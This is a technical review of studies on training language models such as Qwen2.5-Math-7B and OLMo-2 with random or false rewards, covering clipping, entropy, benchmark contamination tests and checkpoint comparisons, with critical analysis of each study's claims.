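With the settings from their runs and $L = 4{,}096$, they prove that $\mathbb{E}|N|$ is at least 17.15 times $\mathbb{E}|C|$. They conclude that the clipping bias is too small to be a meaningful learning signal.

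That does not follow, because the bound compares average absolute sizes, while drift depends on the part of the pushes that doesn't cancel. Under random rewards, the unclipped part may be large, but its push averages zero. Suppose every update has a random push of size 17 and a steady push of size 1. After $n$ updates, the random pushes add up to a distance of about $17\sqrt{n}$ and the steady ones to $n$, so the steady total is larger after about 290 updates. A 300-step run makes 2,400 updates. The real correction is less steady than this, and 17 is only a lower bound on the ratio, so clipping may still be too weak, but the bound doesn't settle whether it is.

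The 0.2% figure has a similar weakness. An average of 0.1% is one token in a 1,000-token solution. If that token is where the model switches from prose to Python, it could matter more than hundreds of others.

Chen and colleagues' experiments are harder to dismiss. Over several runs, accuracy on MATH-500 often improved without clipping and sometimes declined with it. They also tightened the clipping limit from 0.2 to 0.15 and to 0.1, with six runs at each setting. Some runs did not improve, but those that did reached roughly 70% accuracy at every limit. If clipping produced the gain, tightening the limit should have changed the results more.

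The 70% accuracy is close to what the untrained model scores when given the bare question. With or without clipping, successful runs seem to stop at about the accuracy the model already has under a favourable prompt, so their similar final scores are better evidence about the model than about what caused the improvement.

### Clipping and entropy

If clipping favours likely tokens, the model's choices should become less varied. Chen and colleagues measured this as policy entropy,

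$$\mathcal{H}(\pi) = -\sum_{y}\pi(y)\log\pi(y),$$

which is high when probability is spread over many responses $y$ and near zero when one response has almost all of it. Under random rewards, entropy fell steadily in the runs with clipping and rose in the runs without it.

Why would it rise without clipping, when the average gradient is zero? Chen and colleagues show that a zero average gradient cancels only the first-order effect of an update. For a small step of size $\eta$, the average change in entropy is $-c\,\Phi\,\eta^2$, where $c$ is a positive constant and $\Phi$ depends on how unevenly the model spreads its probability. For two options with probabilities $\beta$ and $1-\beta$,

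$$\Phi = 1 + (1-2\beta)\,\log\frac{\beta}{1-\beta}.$$

At $\beta = 0.6$, $\Phi$ is 0.92, so entropy falls on average. At $\beta = 0.9$, $\Phi$ is −0.76, and entropy rises. The sign changes at $\beta = 0.176$ and $\beta = 0.824$. When entropy is already low, it has little room to fall, so random movement tends to raise it. Chen and colleagues estimated $\Phi$ for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 500 training questions, with 64 responses to each. It was negative for 358 of the questions, which fits the rise in entropy that they observed.

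The formula covers a single choice, not a long solution, but the measurements agree with those of Shao and colleagues, who saw the probability of the model's own tokens rise only with clipping. Both groups found that clipping narrows the range of what the model writes, but they disagree about whether this narrowing causes the model's improvement in mathematics.

Chen and colleagues argue that lower entropy can't be the general cause of the accuracy gains, because accuracy did not follow entropy in either direction. Some runs without clipping improved while entropy rose. When they trained the same model on past AIME problems, which are much harder than the DeepScaleR set, clipping lowered entropy, but accuracy fluctuated without meaningful improvement over 20 passes through the data. Without clipping, entropy rose on these problems too, and some runs improved while others got worse.

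Shao and colleagues claimed only that narrowing helps when the model's likely habits are good ones. The failure on AIME fits their account, since a model that usually gets those problems wrong would become more certain of its mistakes. The runs that improved while entropy rose count against it.

Clipping also normally keeps updates small. Chen and colleagues used random rewards and no clipping to train R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model previously trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions. Its MATH-500 score rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps. Around step 150, the gradients grew uncontrollably and accuracy collapsed. The early gain in this run did not require clipping, but clipping might have preserved it.

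### A formula for the damage

If neither clipping nor entropy explains the gains, why do some models improve more than others? Chen and colleagues propose that stronger models benefit because random rewards do them less damage. Take a group of $G$ rollouts, $c$ of them correct. With correct rewards, the average reward in the group is $c/G$, and the correct rollouts together receive

$$c\left(1-\frac{c}{G}\right) = \frac{c(G-c)}{G}$$

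in reward above the average. (This leaves out the division by the standard deviation.) With coin tosses they receive zero on average. Chen and colleagues call the shortfall damage, so

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{damage}] = \frac{c(G-c)}{G}.$$

For $G = 16$, the expected damage falls from 4 when 8 rollouts are correct to 1.75 when 14 are correct. Chen and colleagues see this drop as one reason strong models do better under random rewards.

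But the formula is symmetric. A group with two correct rollouts also has an expected damage of 2 × 14 / 16 = 1.75, so by this measure a very weak model is as safe as a very strong one. The expected damage also equals the entire signal that correct rewards would have supplied, which is small at $c = 14$ because there was little left to teach. Losing less of that signal can make training less disappointing, but it cannot raise accuracy. Under coin-toss rewards, the average push toward correct answers is zero for every $c$.

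A further theorem breaks the symmetry by separating two kinds of error. Let $f$ be the number of wrong answers that the coin rewards and $g$ the number of right answers that it leaves unrewarded. If more than half of the rollouts are correct, cases with $g > f$ account for more of the expected damage than cases with $f > g$, and the share from $f > g$ shrinks as $c$ rises. Rewarded wrong answers outnumber unrewarded right ones in only about 0.03% of groups with 14 correct rollouts out of 16, compared with 99.8% of groups with two. Chen and colleagues infer that strong models suffer less from rewards for wrong answers and are more likely to improve.

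This difference comes largely from how the theorem sorts the cases. Writing out the damage for a particular group gives

$$\text{damage} = \frac{G-c}{G}\,g + \frac{c}{G}\,f.$$

With 14 correct rollouts, the coin leaves seven right answers unrewarded on average, and each adds 1/8 to the damage. It rewards one wrong answer on average, which adds 7/8. Each kind of error therefore contributes 0.875, and the two contributions are equal for any other $c$ as well. Rewarded wrong answers are rarer in a strong model, but each one does proportionately more harm. The theorem, however, attributes all of a group's damage to whichever error is more common in that group.

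The variance of the damage, $c(G-c)/(4G)$, is more useful. It measures how far chance can push a group toward or away from its correct answers. It is 1 at $c = 8$ and 0.44 at $c = 14$, which offers a reason why Chen and colleagues observed that accuracy fluctuates less in models that start near 70% than in models that start near 50%. The predicted effect is modest, though, because the variance at 70% would be only 16% lower than at 50% if every question had the same success rate.

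### Which explanations survive

The three sets of experiments used the same model and kind of reward but differed in ways that could change the outcome. Chen and colleagues list several of these differences in an appendix.

| | Shao and colleagues | Oertell and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training questions | DeepScaleR | MATH | DeepScaleR |
| Learning rate | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 1 × 10⁻⁷ | 5 × 10⁻⁷ |
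| Batch size | 128 | 64 | 128 |
| GRPO with clipping | Consistent gains across seeds | Up with one seed, down with another | Some runs improve, others do not |
| Without clipping | Flat with one update per step, erratic with eight | Flat with RLOO and REBEL | Often improves |

Oertell and colleagues also cut responses off at 1,024 tokens. Their learning rate was a fifth of the others', so each update probably changed the model less. RLOO's results were flat at that rate but might not be with larger updates, since unbiased updates can still change the model a lot in a single run. Chen and colleagues' runs without clipping should also have had an average gradient of zero, yet they improved.

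The prompts may also differ. Chen and colleagues write that Shao and colleagues' prompt left out the instruction to box the final answer, but Shao and colleagues' list of prompts shows that instruction in the default system prompt they used for this model. The two groups could still have arranged the prompt differently. Because this model is so sensitive to its prompt, that could change both the starting score and how much an accidental improvement adds to it.

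Lower entropy does not improve accuracy by itself, and the damage formula does not explain the gains. Both groups found that clipping narrows the model toward its likely habits, which for Qwen2.5-Math-7B include a good one. Clipping probably contributed to Shao and colleagues' gains, because random drift alone would not be expected to raise accuracy across different seeds and four different probabilities of random reward. But clipping is not necessary for gains, because some runs in both groups' experiments improved without it.

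Chance is the most plausible explanation for those runs. The model performs well below its ability under its default prompt, so many accidental changes would help, such as using more Python or repeating itself less. Accidental gains may also last. Shao and colleagues saw that models that reached high accuracy stayed there. A softmax model would produce this because the gradient on a token's own logit is proportional to one minus the token's probability, so further random rewards barely change a habit that is already nearly certain. Bad habits would persist for the same reason, which fits the runs that failed.

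Gupta and Joshi also regard the question as open, since the studies differ in prompts, clipping and models. The competing explanations they list include clipping, benchmark contamination and model strength. A better test of clipping would train many seeds with it and many without, using the same prompt and number of updates, and record Python use in every run. The result matters less for format rewards, whose average gradient isn't zero to begin with.

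## Tests for memorised benchmark answers

When benchmark questions or answers appear in a model's pretraining data, which researchers call contamination, the model may recall some answers without working them out. *Reasoning or Memorization?*, posted in July 2025 by a team at Fudan University and partner institutions and published in 2026 at AAAI, an AI conference, argues that if Qwen2.5-Math-7B had memorised the answers to MATH-500, a coin-toss reward might raise its score by drawing them out, without teaching it any mathematics.

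### Finishing a question from its first words

Outsiders can't search Qwen's pretraining data, so the Fudan team tested whether the model had memorised benchmark questions. They gave it the first part of each question, without a template, and let it continue with greedy decoding. One MATH-500 problem begins "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". Qwen2.5-7B reproduced the rest of the question exactly, which is about whether $2^{24}$ is a perfect $n$th power, and then gave the correct answer, 7. Llama-3.1-8B continued with a different question, about numbers of divisors. Many endings would fit the opening words, so a model is unlikely to produce $2^{24}$ by chance.

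The table shows how often three base models reproduced the remaining 40% of a question word for word after seeing the first 60%.

| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 21.2% | 3.8% |
| AMC (83 problems) | 42.2% | 33.7% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 13.3% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Minerva Math | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 0% | 0% | 0% |

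Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 273 of the 500 MATH-500 questions, and Llama completed 19. None of the three models completed any questions from the two 2025 tests, which are newer than the models. This is strong evidence that Qwen's pretraining data contained much of MATH-500. Older tests have not necessarily leaked into the training data, since the Qwen models completed only one of the 272 questions in Minerva Math, which has been public since 2022.

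A few matches are weak evidence of memorisation when 80% of each question is shown, because short endings are easier to guess. At that cutoff, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed five of the 30 AIME 2025 questions and Llama completed three, although neither model can have seen them.

The test can also miss contamination. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 question, Qwen3-14B-Base completed 43.6% of the questions, but the chat version built on it completed only 7.4%. Both models solved 74.0% of the questions when given the full text. Later training had evidently made the model less likely to reproduce the questions, but this doesn't show that they were no longer stored in it.

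### Knowing the question and knowing the answer

The Fudan team also checked whether the model's continuation contained the right answer, since a model could reproduce a question without having memorised its answer. Qwen2.5-Math-7B answered 72.2% of MATH-500 correctly when given the full questions, 53.6% when given the first 60% of each question, and 41.2% when given the first 40%. On the AMC set, it correctly answered 44 of 83 problems from the full text and 36 from the first 40%. It is very unlikely to have worked out most of those 36 answers from less than half of each question.

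The paper compares Qwen2.5-Math-7B's 53.6% with 2.4% for Llama-3.1-8B when both models saw only the first 60% of each question. That comparison exaggerates the difference, because Llama answered only 1.6% correctly even with the full questions. The instruction-tuned Llama is a better comparison. It answered 43.6% correctly from the full questions and 15.0% from the first 60%, which suggests that a model can get a fair number of answers by guessing or from what the first part reveals. With the shortened questions, Qwen2.5-Math-7B kept 74% of its full-question score and the instruction-tuned Llama kept 34%.

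Results on AIME 2024 show that a model can memorise a question's text without memorising its answer. Given the first 80% of each question, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 17 of the 30 exactly but answered only four correctly, the same number as when given the full text.

*The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) describes a similar audit. When shown 80% of each question, Qwen2.5-Math-7B answered 58.0% of MATH-500 and none of AIME 2025. Part of that difference must come from difficulty, since the model solves few AIME 2025 problems even when it sees the full text. The audit also included SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, to check whether Qwen models are just unusually good at completing text. Qwen models had no consistent advantage on SimpleQA, although mathematics questions follow stock patterns and may be easier to complete. The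 paper treats partial-prompt completion as a precise but incomplete sign of contamination and recommends combining it with text matching and new test sets.

### Arithmetic generated at random

Contamination shows that a model could have recalled answers, but not that recall caused the gains from false rewards. Qwen might instead have improved because it is better at mathematics than Llama. To separate the two explanations, the Fudan team built RandomCalculation, a set of problems that no model could have memorised.

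A program starts with whole numbers from 0 to 100 and fractions, squares and cubes made from them. It then joins randomly chosen expressions with addition, subtraction, multiplication or division until it reaches the required number of steps, from one to 20. There are 1,000 problems at each length. One five-step problem is

$$45^2 - \frac{94}{6} \Big/ \left(\frac{76}{4} \Big/ \frac{19}{5} - 35^3\right) + 81^2 = 8586.00036544592.$$

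Even with only whole numbers, six numbers and five operators can form about $10^{15}$ expressions for a single arrangement of the brackets. A model may have seen plenty of arithmetic in pretraining, but it almost certainly hasn't seen these problems with their answers.

With answers this precise, an exact match is so rare that an ordinary correctness reward would nearly always be zero. The correct reward in this experiment therefore gives partial credit. For a model's answer $a$ and a reference $b$,

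$$r = 1 - 0.5\,\min(|a-b|,\,1) - 0.5\,\min\!\left(\frac{|a-b|}{|b|+10^{-6}},\,1\right).$$

In the example, an answer of 8586 earns 0.9998 and 8585 earns just under 0.5. An answer of 4293, half the right value, still earns 0.25.

The team trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on 700 five-step problems and tested it on another 300, then did the same with ten-step problems. They plotted the results over about 300 training steps but did not state final values.

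| Reward | Result on new RandomCalculation problems |
|---|---|
| Correct, with partial credit | Rises steadily and passes the untrained model's best of 16 attempts |
| Coin toss, two runs | Unstable, with small gains at most |
| Common wrong answer | Stays near the starting level or gains slightly |
| Inverted (1 minus the correct reward) | Collapses quickly |

On MATH-500, by contrast, rewards based on a coin toss and rewards based on wrong labels both clearly raised the same model's accuracy in the team's own runs. The team concludes that such false rewards help Qwen only on leaked problems, and that the experiment rules out general mathematical ability as the explanation.

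That conclusion is too strong, because the two experiments differ in more than contamination. The earlier gains came from training on varied competition problems, while these runs trained on long calculations. Ten-step arithmetic is also hard for this model. If false rewards mainly make a model more consistent in using a method it already has, they should help little on problems where it has no reliable method. The curves would be flat whether the model lacked leaked answers or a good method. A closer comparison would train one model on DeepScaleR with random rewards and test it on both MATH-500 and uncontaminated problems of similar difficulty.

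The published version of *Reasoning or Memorization?* attributes the slight improvement under false rewards to the model learning the answer format, and notes that the improvement fades between five and ten steps. For MATH-500, the Fudan team argue that the correct answers already have high probability and only the answer format is unlikely, so random rewards bring out the stored answers once the model has learned the format. They reject Shao and colleagues' explanation that training brings out the habit of writing Python. But the two explanations are compatible, because Qwen wrote valid Python even after truncated questions, and the leaked solutions may have contained code.

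Their other evidence for recall is weaker. They compared the model's responses before and after random-reward training using ROUGE-L, which measures shared word sequences on a scale from 0 to 1. The overlap was 0.601 on MATH-500 and 0.251 on ten-step calculations. But in a long calculation, one early difference changes all the later decimals, so the overlap would be lower there even if the model had memorised nothing. The team also found that the model gave high probabilities to the numbers in its MATH-500 answers, both before and after training. The model could have remembered these numbers, but they would also be easy to predict if the preceding lines had just worked them out.

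### Inside a model trained on false rewards

In *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (January 2026, ICML 2026), Yan, Li and colleagues looked for memory retrieval inside the model. They compared the original Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a version that Shao and colleagues had trained on spurious rewards.

They began with perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a model. For an answer of $T$ tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$ to a question $X$, it is

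$$\text{PPL} = \left(\prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{1}{P(y_t \mid X, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})}\right)^{1/T}.$$

A perplexity of 4 means that a model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. During 150 steps of training on wrong labels, Qwen's perplexity on the correct MATH-500 answers fell, while its perplexity on the full text, including the question, rose. In Llama and OLMo models, both measures rose. On LiveMathBench, Qwen's perplexity stayed high.

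Yan and colleagues call this a paradox and interpret it as a shortcut from the question to a stored answer that weakens ordinary language modelling. Recall would produce this pattern, but so might training that improves how a model answers without rewarding it for predicting questions. The comparison covers only checkpoints trained with wrong labels, so it doesn't show whether a correctness reward would have the same effect. Wrong labels also seem to teach a model more than a format reward does, and the result may not carry over to random rewards.

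The group used activation patching to find where the change happens. The model has 28 layers, and each passes a set of numbers, called activations, to the next. The researchers copied one layer's activations from the trained model into the untrained model and checked whether this made it answer correctly. Copying from the feed-forward blocks, which transform the information at each word, produced more correct answers than copying from the attention blocks, which move information between words.

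Recovery was high from the early layers through layer 20, then dropped sharply at layer 21. Yan and colleagues conclude that layers 18 to 20 trigger the retrieval of a memorised answer, and that later layers adapt the model's internal representation so that the answer can reach the output. The evidence for layers 18 to 20 in particular comes from the group's other measurements, because recovery from patching was also high in earlier layers. At layers 18 to 20, the internal paths of problems they regard as leaked separated most strongly from those of problems they regard as safely solved, and a simple classifier told the two kinds apart best at layer 20.

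One example shows how hard it is to recognise retrieval. The problem gives the inequality −4 < 2(x − 1) < 8, whose solution has the form a < x < b, and asks for a + b. In one attempt, the model found a = −1 and b = 5 and correctly answered 4. In another, it forgot to add 1 to the upper bound, used b = 4 and answered 3. Yan and colleagues report that late layers still favoured "4" in the failed attempt, and take this as evidence of a stored answer. But 4 was also the model's incorrect value for b, and 3 is the correct sum for that value, so the algebra mistake explains the failure without any lapse of memory.

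### Which problems count as leaked

For the internal analysis, the researchers treated a problem as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards, and as stable if the model got it right both times. They then restored the original feed-forward weights in selected layers of the trained model.

| Model tested on the "leaked" problems | MATH-500 | Minerva Math |
|---|---|---|
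| Untrained | 78% | 50% |
| Trained | 98% | 88% |
| Trained, layers 18–20 restored | 86% | 72% |
| Trained, layers 21–22 restored | 92% | 78% |

The first row is odd because the untrained model solved 78% of the MATH-500 group, when it should score near zero on problems it gets wrong. Either the prompt or the sampling must have made a large difference. Yan and colleagues attribute the 78% to contamination before training. It could equally mean that the untrained model was already able to solve most of these problems and had failed them the first time for another reason, such as repetition or a missing box.

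The result also depends partly on how the problems were sorted. Restoring some of the old weights makes the trained model more like the untrained one, so whatever caused the improvement, accuracy should fall on problems that only the trained model had solved and stay high on those that both had solved. The larger drop from restoring layers 18 to 20 suggests that these layers matter more than layers 21 and 22, but not that they hold memorised answers.

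It is also unclear whether Minerva Math is contaminated. The group chose it as a contaminated test because its score changed so much under false rewards, and they report that the trained model was better at completing truncated questions from problems whose answers had changed from wrong to right. In the Fudan team's test, however, the untrained model completed only one of the 272 questions when given the first 60% of each, which is close to its result on LiveMathBench. Restoring layers 18 to 20 lowered the score by 16 points on Minerva Math and 12 on MATH-500. If Minerva Math is mostly clean, the same layers matter for gains that have little to do with leaked questions.

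The partial-prompt test could label questions as memorised or not, independently of the training result. If recall causes the gains, they should be much larger on the 273 MATH-500 questions that the untrained model can complete from a partial prompt than on the other 227.

### Turning selected neurons up and down

Yan and colleagues also tried to control the suspected retrieval directly. In each layer, they selected ten highly active neurons that pushed the output toward the tokens of the correct answer. They then multiplied these neurons' activity by a factor between 0 and 3 while the model answered.

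Layer 18 had the largest effect on the contaminated tests. Turning its neurons down lowered accuracy by 3.8 points, and turning them up raised it by 4.4. On clean problems, the changes followed no consistent pattern. The effect is small next to the 20 or more points that false rewards added on MATH-500, so these neurons can account for only part of the gain. The selection rule also chose neurons that favour the correct answer, so amplifying them could raise accuracy even if the model had never seen the problem.

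A wider sweep over all 28 layers weakens the case for layer 18. Some other layers show swings as large as layer 18's, and the sweep's scores change in steps of 2.5 points, which implies that it used 40 problems.

A more selective version halved the activity of 50 neurons only when a classifier at layer 19 flagged a question as apparently leaked. The classifier flagged 79 of the 128 MATH-500 problems whose answers had changed from wrong to right. The intervention removed 19 correct answers, which lowered accuracy on the 128 problems from 100% to 85.2%, but 60 of the 79 flagged problems stayed solved. The classifier flagged no questions from AIME 2025 or LiveMathBench. That selectivity is useful for an audit, although the classifier may partly be detecting the style or difficulty of MATH-500 questions.

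The evidence from other models is mixed. In Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, restoring layers 18 to 20 cut correct answers on 38 "leaked" problems from 15 (39.5%) to one (2.6%). Qwen3-8B showed signs of contamination and improved under false rewards, but its patching results resembled those of Llama and OLMo. Llama and OLMo are limited controls because they barely improved, leaving little gain to trace to any layer. A model that improves under false rewards on problems it has demonstrably never seen would be a more informative control.

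### The small gain on a clean test

Qwen2.5-Math-7B also improved slightly on LiveMathBench, which Yan and colleagues used as a clean control. It improved on the same questions under correct, wrong and random rewards, so the cause is probably something that all the training runs share. Yan and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to set out its solutions in a standard form and was making better use of abilities it already had. They call this format alignment and distinguish it from memorisation.

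Format alignment should also occur on MATH-500, where the untrained model often fails to give a readable answer. Some of the 128 problems that went from wrong to right must therefore be ones the model could already solve but had not answered in a form the checker accepted. The analysis counts all 128 as leaked, which probably overstates the role of memory.

Scores also rose in experiments where there was no sign of leaked questions. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Mirage or Method?*, ran the partial-prompt test on logic tasks from KOR-Bench, a benchmark designed to depend little on prior knowledge. Qwen2.5-7B completed none of the questions in the Operation category, but random rewards still raised its score there from 27.2% to 53.6%, and correct rewards raised it to 82.4%. Memorised answers are unlikely to explain the random-reward gain. Shao and colleagues also found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B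 kept its accuracy when they changed the numbers in benchmark questions, which counts against simple recall because a memorised answer would then be wrong.

*Exploration vs Exploitation* offers a less convincing counterexample. Random rewards improved a Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 on MATH-500, while Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which may be contaminated, did not make similar gains. Chen and colleagues conclude that contamination can't account for the improvements. But they also say that the distilled Llama's base model and teacher both show contamination on MATH-500, so the Llama's gain can't rule out memorisation. The small Qwen model's result is more useful evidence because it suggests that having seen the questions is not enough for random rewards to help.

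## Comparisons across base models, tasks and checkpoints

The Qwen and Llama families differ in architecture, pretraining data and contamination, so comparing them can't easily show which features of a starting model let random rewards help. Checkpoints saved at different points in a single model's training differ much less. In *Probe with Participation Trophies* (September 2026), Mao, Yu and colleagues gave dozens of such checkpoints the same rewards and compared how they responded.

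### Three stages in the training of OLMo-2

Mao and colleagues mainly used OLMo-2-7B. Its pretraining covered 3.9 trillion tokens, mostly web text, and a later phase called mid-training added up to 50 billion tokens of selected, more task-focused text. They trained 37 checkpoints on arithmetic word problems generated from templates and tested them on 200 other problems. Each run had 500 updates, with four responses to one question per update. They trained every checkpoint four times with a correctness reward and eight times with a reward decided by a coin toss.

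| Checkpoint | Before | Correctness reward, mean | Coin toss, mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34 billion tokens | 0.5% | 0.9% | 1.0% |
| End of pretraining | 2.5% | 82.0% | 6.8% |
| 5 billion tokens into mid-training | 13.5% | 99.4% | 40.3% |
| End of mid-training | 20.5% | 99.4% | 13.8% |

Early in pretraining, neither correctness rewards nor random rewards help. Later, only correctness rewards help, and in mid-training random rewards can help too. Mao and colleagues call these stages dormant, receptive and autodidactic. A checkpoint's score before training with a reward doesn't predict how much the reward will help. The model scored 3.5% after both 462 and 839 billion tokens, but the correctness reward raised the earlier checkpoint to an average of 5.3% and the later one to 31.1%.

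The third stage is unreliable, as the last row of the table shows. Across the twelve mid-training checkpoints, the mean change under random rewards ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points and was negative at four checkpoints. The average gain over all 96 runs was about 3.7 points. Even at the most responsive checkpoint, four runs ended between 59.0% and 77.5% and the other four between 2.5% and 17.5%.

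The paper's main charts plot the best run at each checkpoint, which makes random rewards look far more useful than they usually were. In another task, the model read eight facts about invented people and had to say which city someone lived in. A checkpoint from early in mid-training scored 55.0% before any reinforcement learning. The best of eight random-reward runs reached 81.0%, but the mean was 18.2%, and seven runs ended below the starting score. Random rewards lowered the mean score at all four mid-training checkpoints tested on this task, while the correctness reward brought every run to at least 99%.

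Gains also disappeared during training. On the arithmetic problems, 35 of the 96 mid-training runs reached 50% accuracy at some scheduled test, but only 15 were still at or above 50% at the end. Shao and colleagues had found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B kept its high accuracy after reaching it.

OLMo-3-7B went through the same stages, with large random-reward gains appearing only late in mid-training. SmolLM2-1.7B reached the second stage but not the third. The cause of the third stage is unclear. OLMo-2's mid-training text included grade-school mathematics problems much like those in the test, so training on such problems may matter as much as general progress.

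### Answers that the scorer missed

The starting scores are low partly because of how the model lays out its answers. The prompt asked for the final number on its own line after four hash signs, but the main scorer accepted the last number in the response if it found no better match. Some checkpoints answer the question and then invent another one, so the scorer can take a number from the invented question. When Mao and colleagues ignored everything from the start of the next question, the score at the end of pretraining rose from 2.5% to 41.5%. About half of the 79.5-point gain from the correctness reward could therefore come from the model learning to stop after it answers the question.

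The random-reward gains look different because following the requested format can't explain them. The models mostly abandoned that format. A strict scorer that accepted only the requested line gave all 15 successful runs scores below 50%, and 11 of them scored zero. In one example from a related run, the model correctly calculated $60 in change but stated it in an ordinary sentence. A developer using a strict checker would have missed most of the improvement.

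### The same responses and the same coin tosses

Chen and colleagues attribute the gains from random rewards to stronger models writing fewer wrong answers that could be rewarded by chance. If they are right, two models trained on the same responses with the same rewards should benefit about equally. Mao and colleagues tested this with the last pretraining checkpoint and the first mid-training checkpoint, which had seen 5 billion more tokens.

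Mao and colleagues had each checkpoint write four responses to each of 500 questions. They then trained both checkpoints on both sets of responses, with the same coin tosses and starting values for the added weights that training adjusts. They repeated this 16 times with new responses and new coin tosses.

| Source of the responses | Checkpoint trained | Before | Mean gain | Best run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
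| Pretraining | Pretraining | 2.5% | +0.6 | 9.5% |
| Pretraining | Mid-training | 13.5% | +4.5 | 80.0% |
| Mid-training | Pretraining | 2.5% | +2.9 | 14.0% |
| Mid-training | Mid-training | 13.5% | +13.7 | 57.0% |

Within each source, the coin rewarded the same number of wrong answers for both checkpoints, so that number can't explain why the mid-training checkpoint gained more. The quality of the responses may still matter, since that checkpoint gained most from its own responses. But some of the effect must depend on how a model uses its training material.

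However, the mean gain of 4.5 points depends heavily on the single run that reached 80.0%. Without that run, it would be 0.4 points. On the responses from the pretraining checkpoint, the mid-training checkpoint gained more in only six of the 16 pairs and less in nine. Mao and colleagues planned six comparisons in advance, and one remained significant after correction for multiple testing. In that comparison, the mid-training checkpoint's score on the pretraining checkpoint's responses moved further, whether up or down.

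The scoring problem affects this experiment too. When the scorer ignored invented questions, the pretraining checkpoint started at 41.5% and the mid-training checkpoint at 14.5%, which reverses their order. After training, the pretraining checkpoint had fallen to 28.8% or 21.2%, depending on the source of the responses, while the mid-training checkpoint had risen to 38.4% or 39.3%. These results fit Chen and colleagues' explanation even less well. They also make it harder to argue that the mid-training checkpoint simply had more latent ability.

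These updates used no clipping, so the 13.7-point mean gain adds to the evidence that random rewards can help without it. But the responses came from fixed copies of the models, whereas ordinary training samples new responses as the model changes. Mao and colleagues therefore say that the experiment doesn't test Chen and colleagues' theorem in the setting it covers.

### Random tokens in a mathematics prompt

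A coin-toss reward contains no information about the right answer, but a model might still learn something from the prompt. To find out which part of the prompt matters, Mao and colleagues trained the last mid-training checkpoint, which scored 20.5%, on two kinds of altered prompts. One kind replaced the question with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve the math problem, show the reasoning and put the answer on the marked line. The other consisted entirely of random tokens. The reward was always a coin toss, and the test used real problems with the normal instruction.

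| Training prompt | Runs | Mean | Best | Runs that gained over 10 points | Runs that ended at 5% or less |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic problems | 32 | 14.0% | 78.0% | 3 | 15 |
| The same problems with their words shuffled | 16 | 15.6% | 55.5% | 2 | 6 |
| Unrelated exam questions | 16 | 23.3% | 86.5% | 2 | 1 |
| Random tokens with the instruction | 32 | 17.5% | 68.5% | 4 | 8 |
| Random tokens only | 32 | 20.4% | 23.0% | 0 | 0 |

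The best run's score rose from 20.5% to 68.5% with the instruction and the answer format in place, even though training included no mathematics problems. With random tokens only, every score recorded during training stayed between 14.5% and 23%.

The instruction and the answer layout were the only meaningful text left in the prompt, but they were enough to make the model write something like a mathematics solution. The coin toss then reinforced or suppressed whatever it wrote. So an instruction and answer layout can direct training toward a kind of response even when the reward doesn't depend on what the model writes.

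However, the mean with the instruction was 17.5%, 3 points below the starting score, and real arithmetic problems produced the lowest mean of all. With the instruction, 16 of 32 runs moved up or down by more than 10 points, compared with none of the runs on random tokens only. That difference is far too large to be chance, but the difference in large gains alone, four runs against none, could be due to chance.

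Mao and colleagues define the benefit of random-reward training as the expected score after training minus the score before, which is −3.0 points for these runs. Picking the 68.5% model from the 32 requires a test with known answers. They calculate that choosing one of $N$ runs can carry at most $\log_2 N$ bits of information, or 5 bits here. That is very little, but it can be enough to separate a model that scores 68.5% from one that scores zero.

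A simpler explanation for the contrast may also be that the test prompts contained the same instruction as the training prompts, so training with it changed how the model behaves under that wording. Training on bare random tokens changed the weights by a similar amount, but mostly affected behavior on prompts that the test never uses. The bare strings also excluded digits and words such as "solve" and "answer", and no run separated the instruction from the answer format.

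Other models gave similarly mixed results over eight runs each. With the instruction, Qwen2.5-7B improved by 6.6 points on average and reached 91.5% in its best run. Llama-3.1-8B lost 8.9 points on average, although one run rose from 25.5% to 64.0%.

### Tasks that a model can already sometimes solve

Checkpoints show that the same reward can have different effects on one model at different times. The effect also depends on the task. In *Mirage or Method?*, posted in August 2025 and published at ICLR 2026, Wu and colleagues propose that false rewards work where a model is already good at the task, which they call model-task alignment. They measure it with pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts is right. If $c$ of $n$ sampled responses to a question are correct, the estimate is

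$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}.$$

If a model solves a problem in two of 16 responses, its pass@1 is 12.5% but its pass@8 is 77%. It can already solve the problem, and the main improvement left is to solve it more often.

Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for 300 steps, using competition problems for the mathematics tests and synthetic puzzles for the logic tests. They class both models as strong on Operation, a set of problems about newly defined operations, and weak on the SynLogic puzzles. In mathematics, they class Qwen as strong and Llama as weak. The last column shows the results of training on one question, which an algorithm picked because the rewards for it varied.

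| Model and test | Before | Correct | Coin toss | Wrong label | Format | One question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, MATH-500 | 40.8 | 71.0 | 57.5 | 57.0 | 55.3 | 65.2 |
| Qwen, Operation | 27.2 | 82.4 | 53.6 | 60.8 | 37.2 | 69.2 |
| Qwen, SynLogic | 1.5 | 42.6 | 10.2 | 0.0 | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| Llama, MATH-500 | 32.5 | 38.6 | 26.8 | 26.4 | 31.5 | 30.3 |
| Llama, Operation | 60.4 | 76.0 | 69.2 | 70.0 | 68.8 | 69.2 |
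| Llama, SynLogic | 0.8 | 21.0 | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The correctness reward helped on every test and always gave the best results. The format reward and single-question training helped only on the three tests where the model was already strong. Llama's gains on Operation also show that false rewards can help outside the Qwen family. Llama wrote no code on that test before or after training, so Python use cannot explain its gain.

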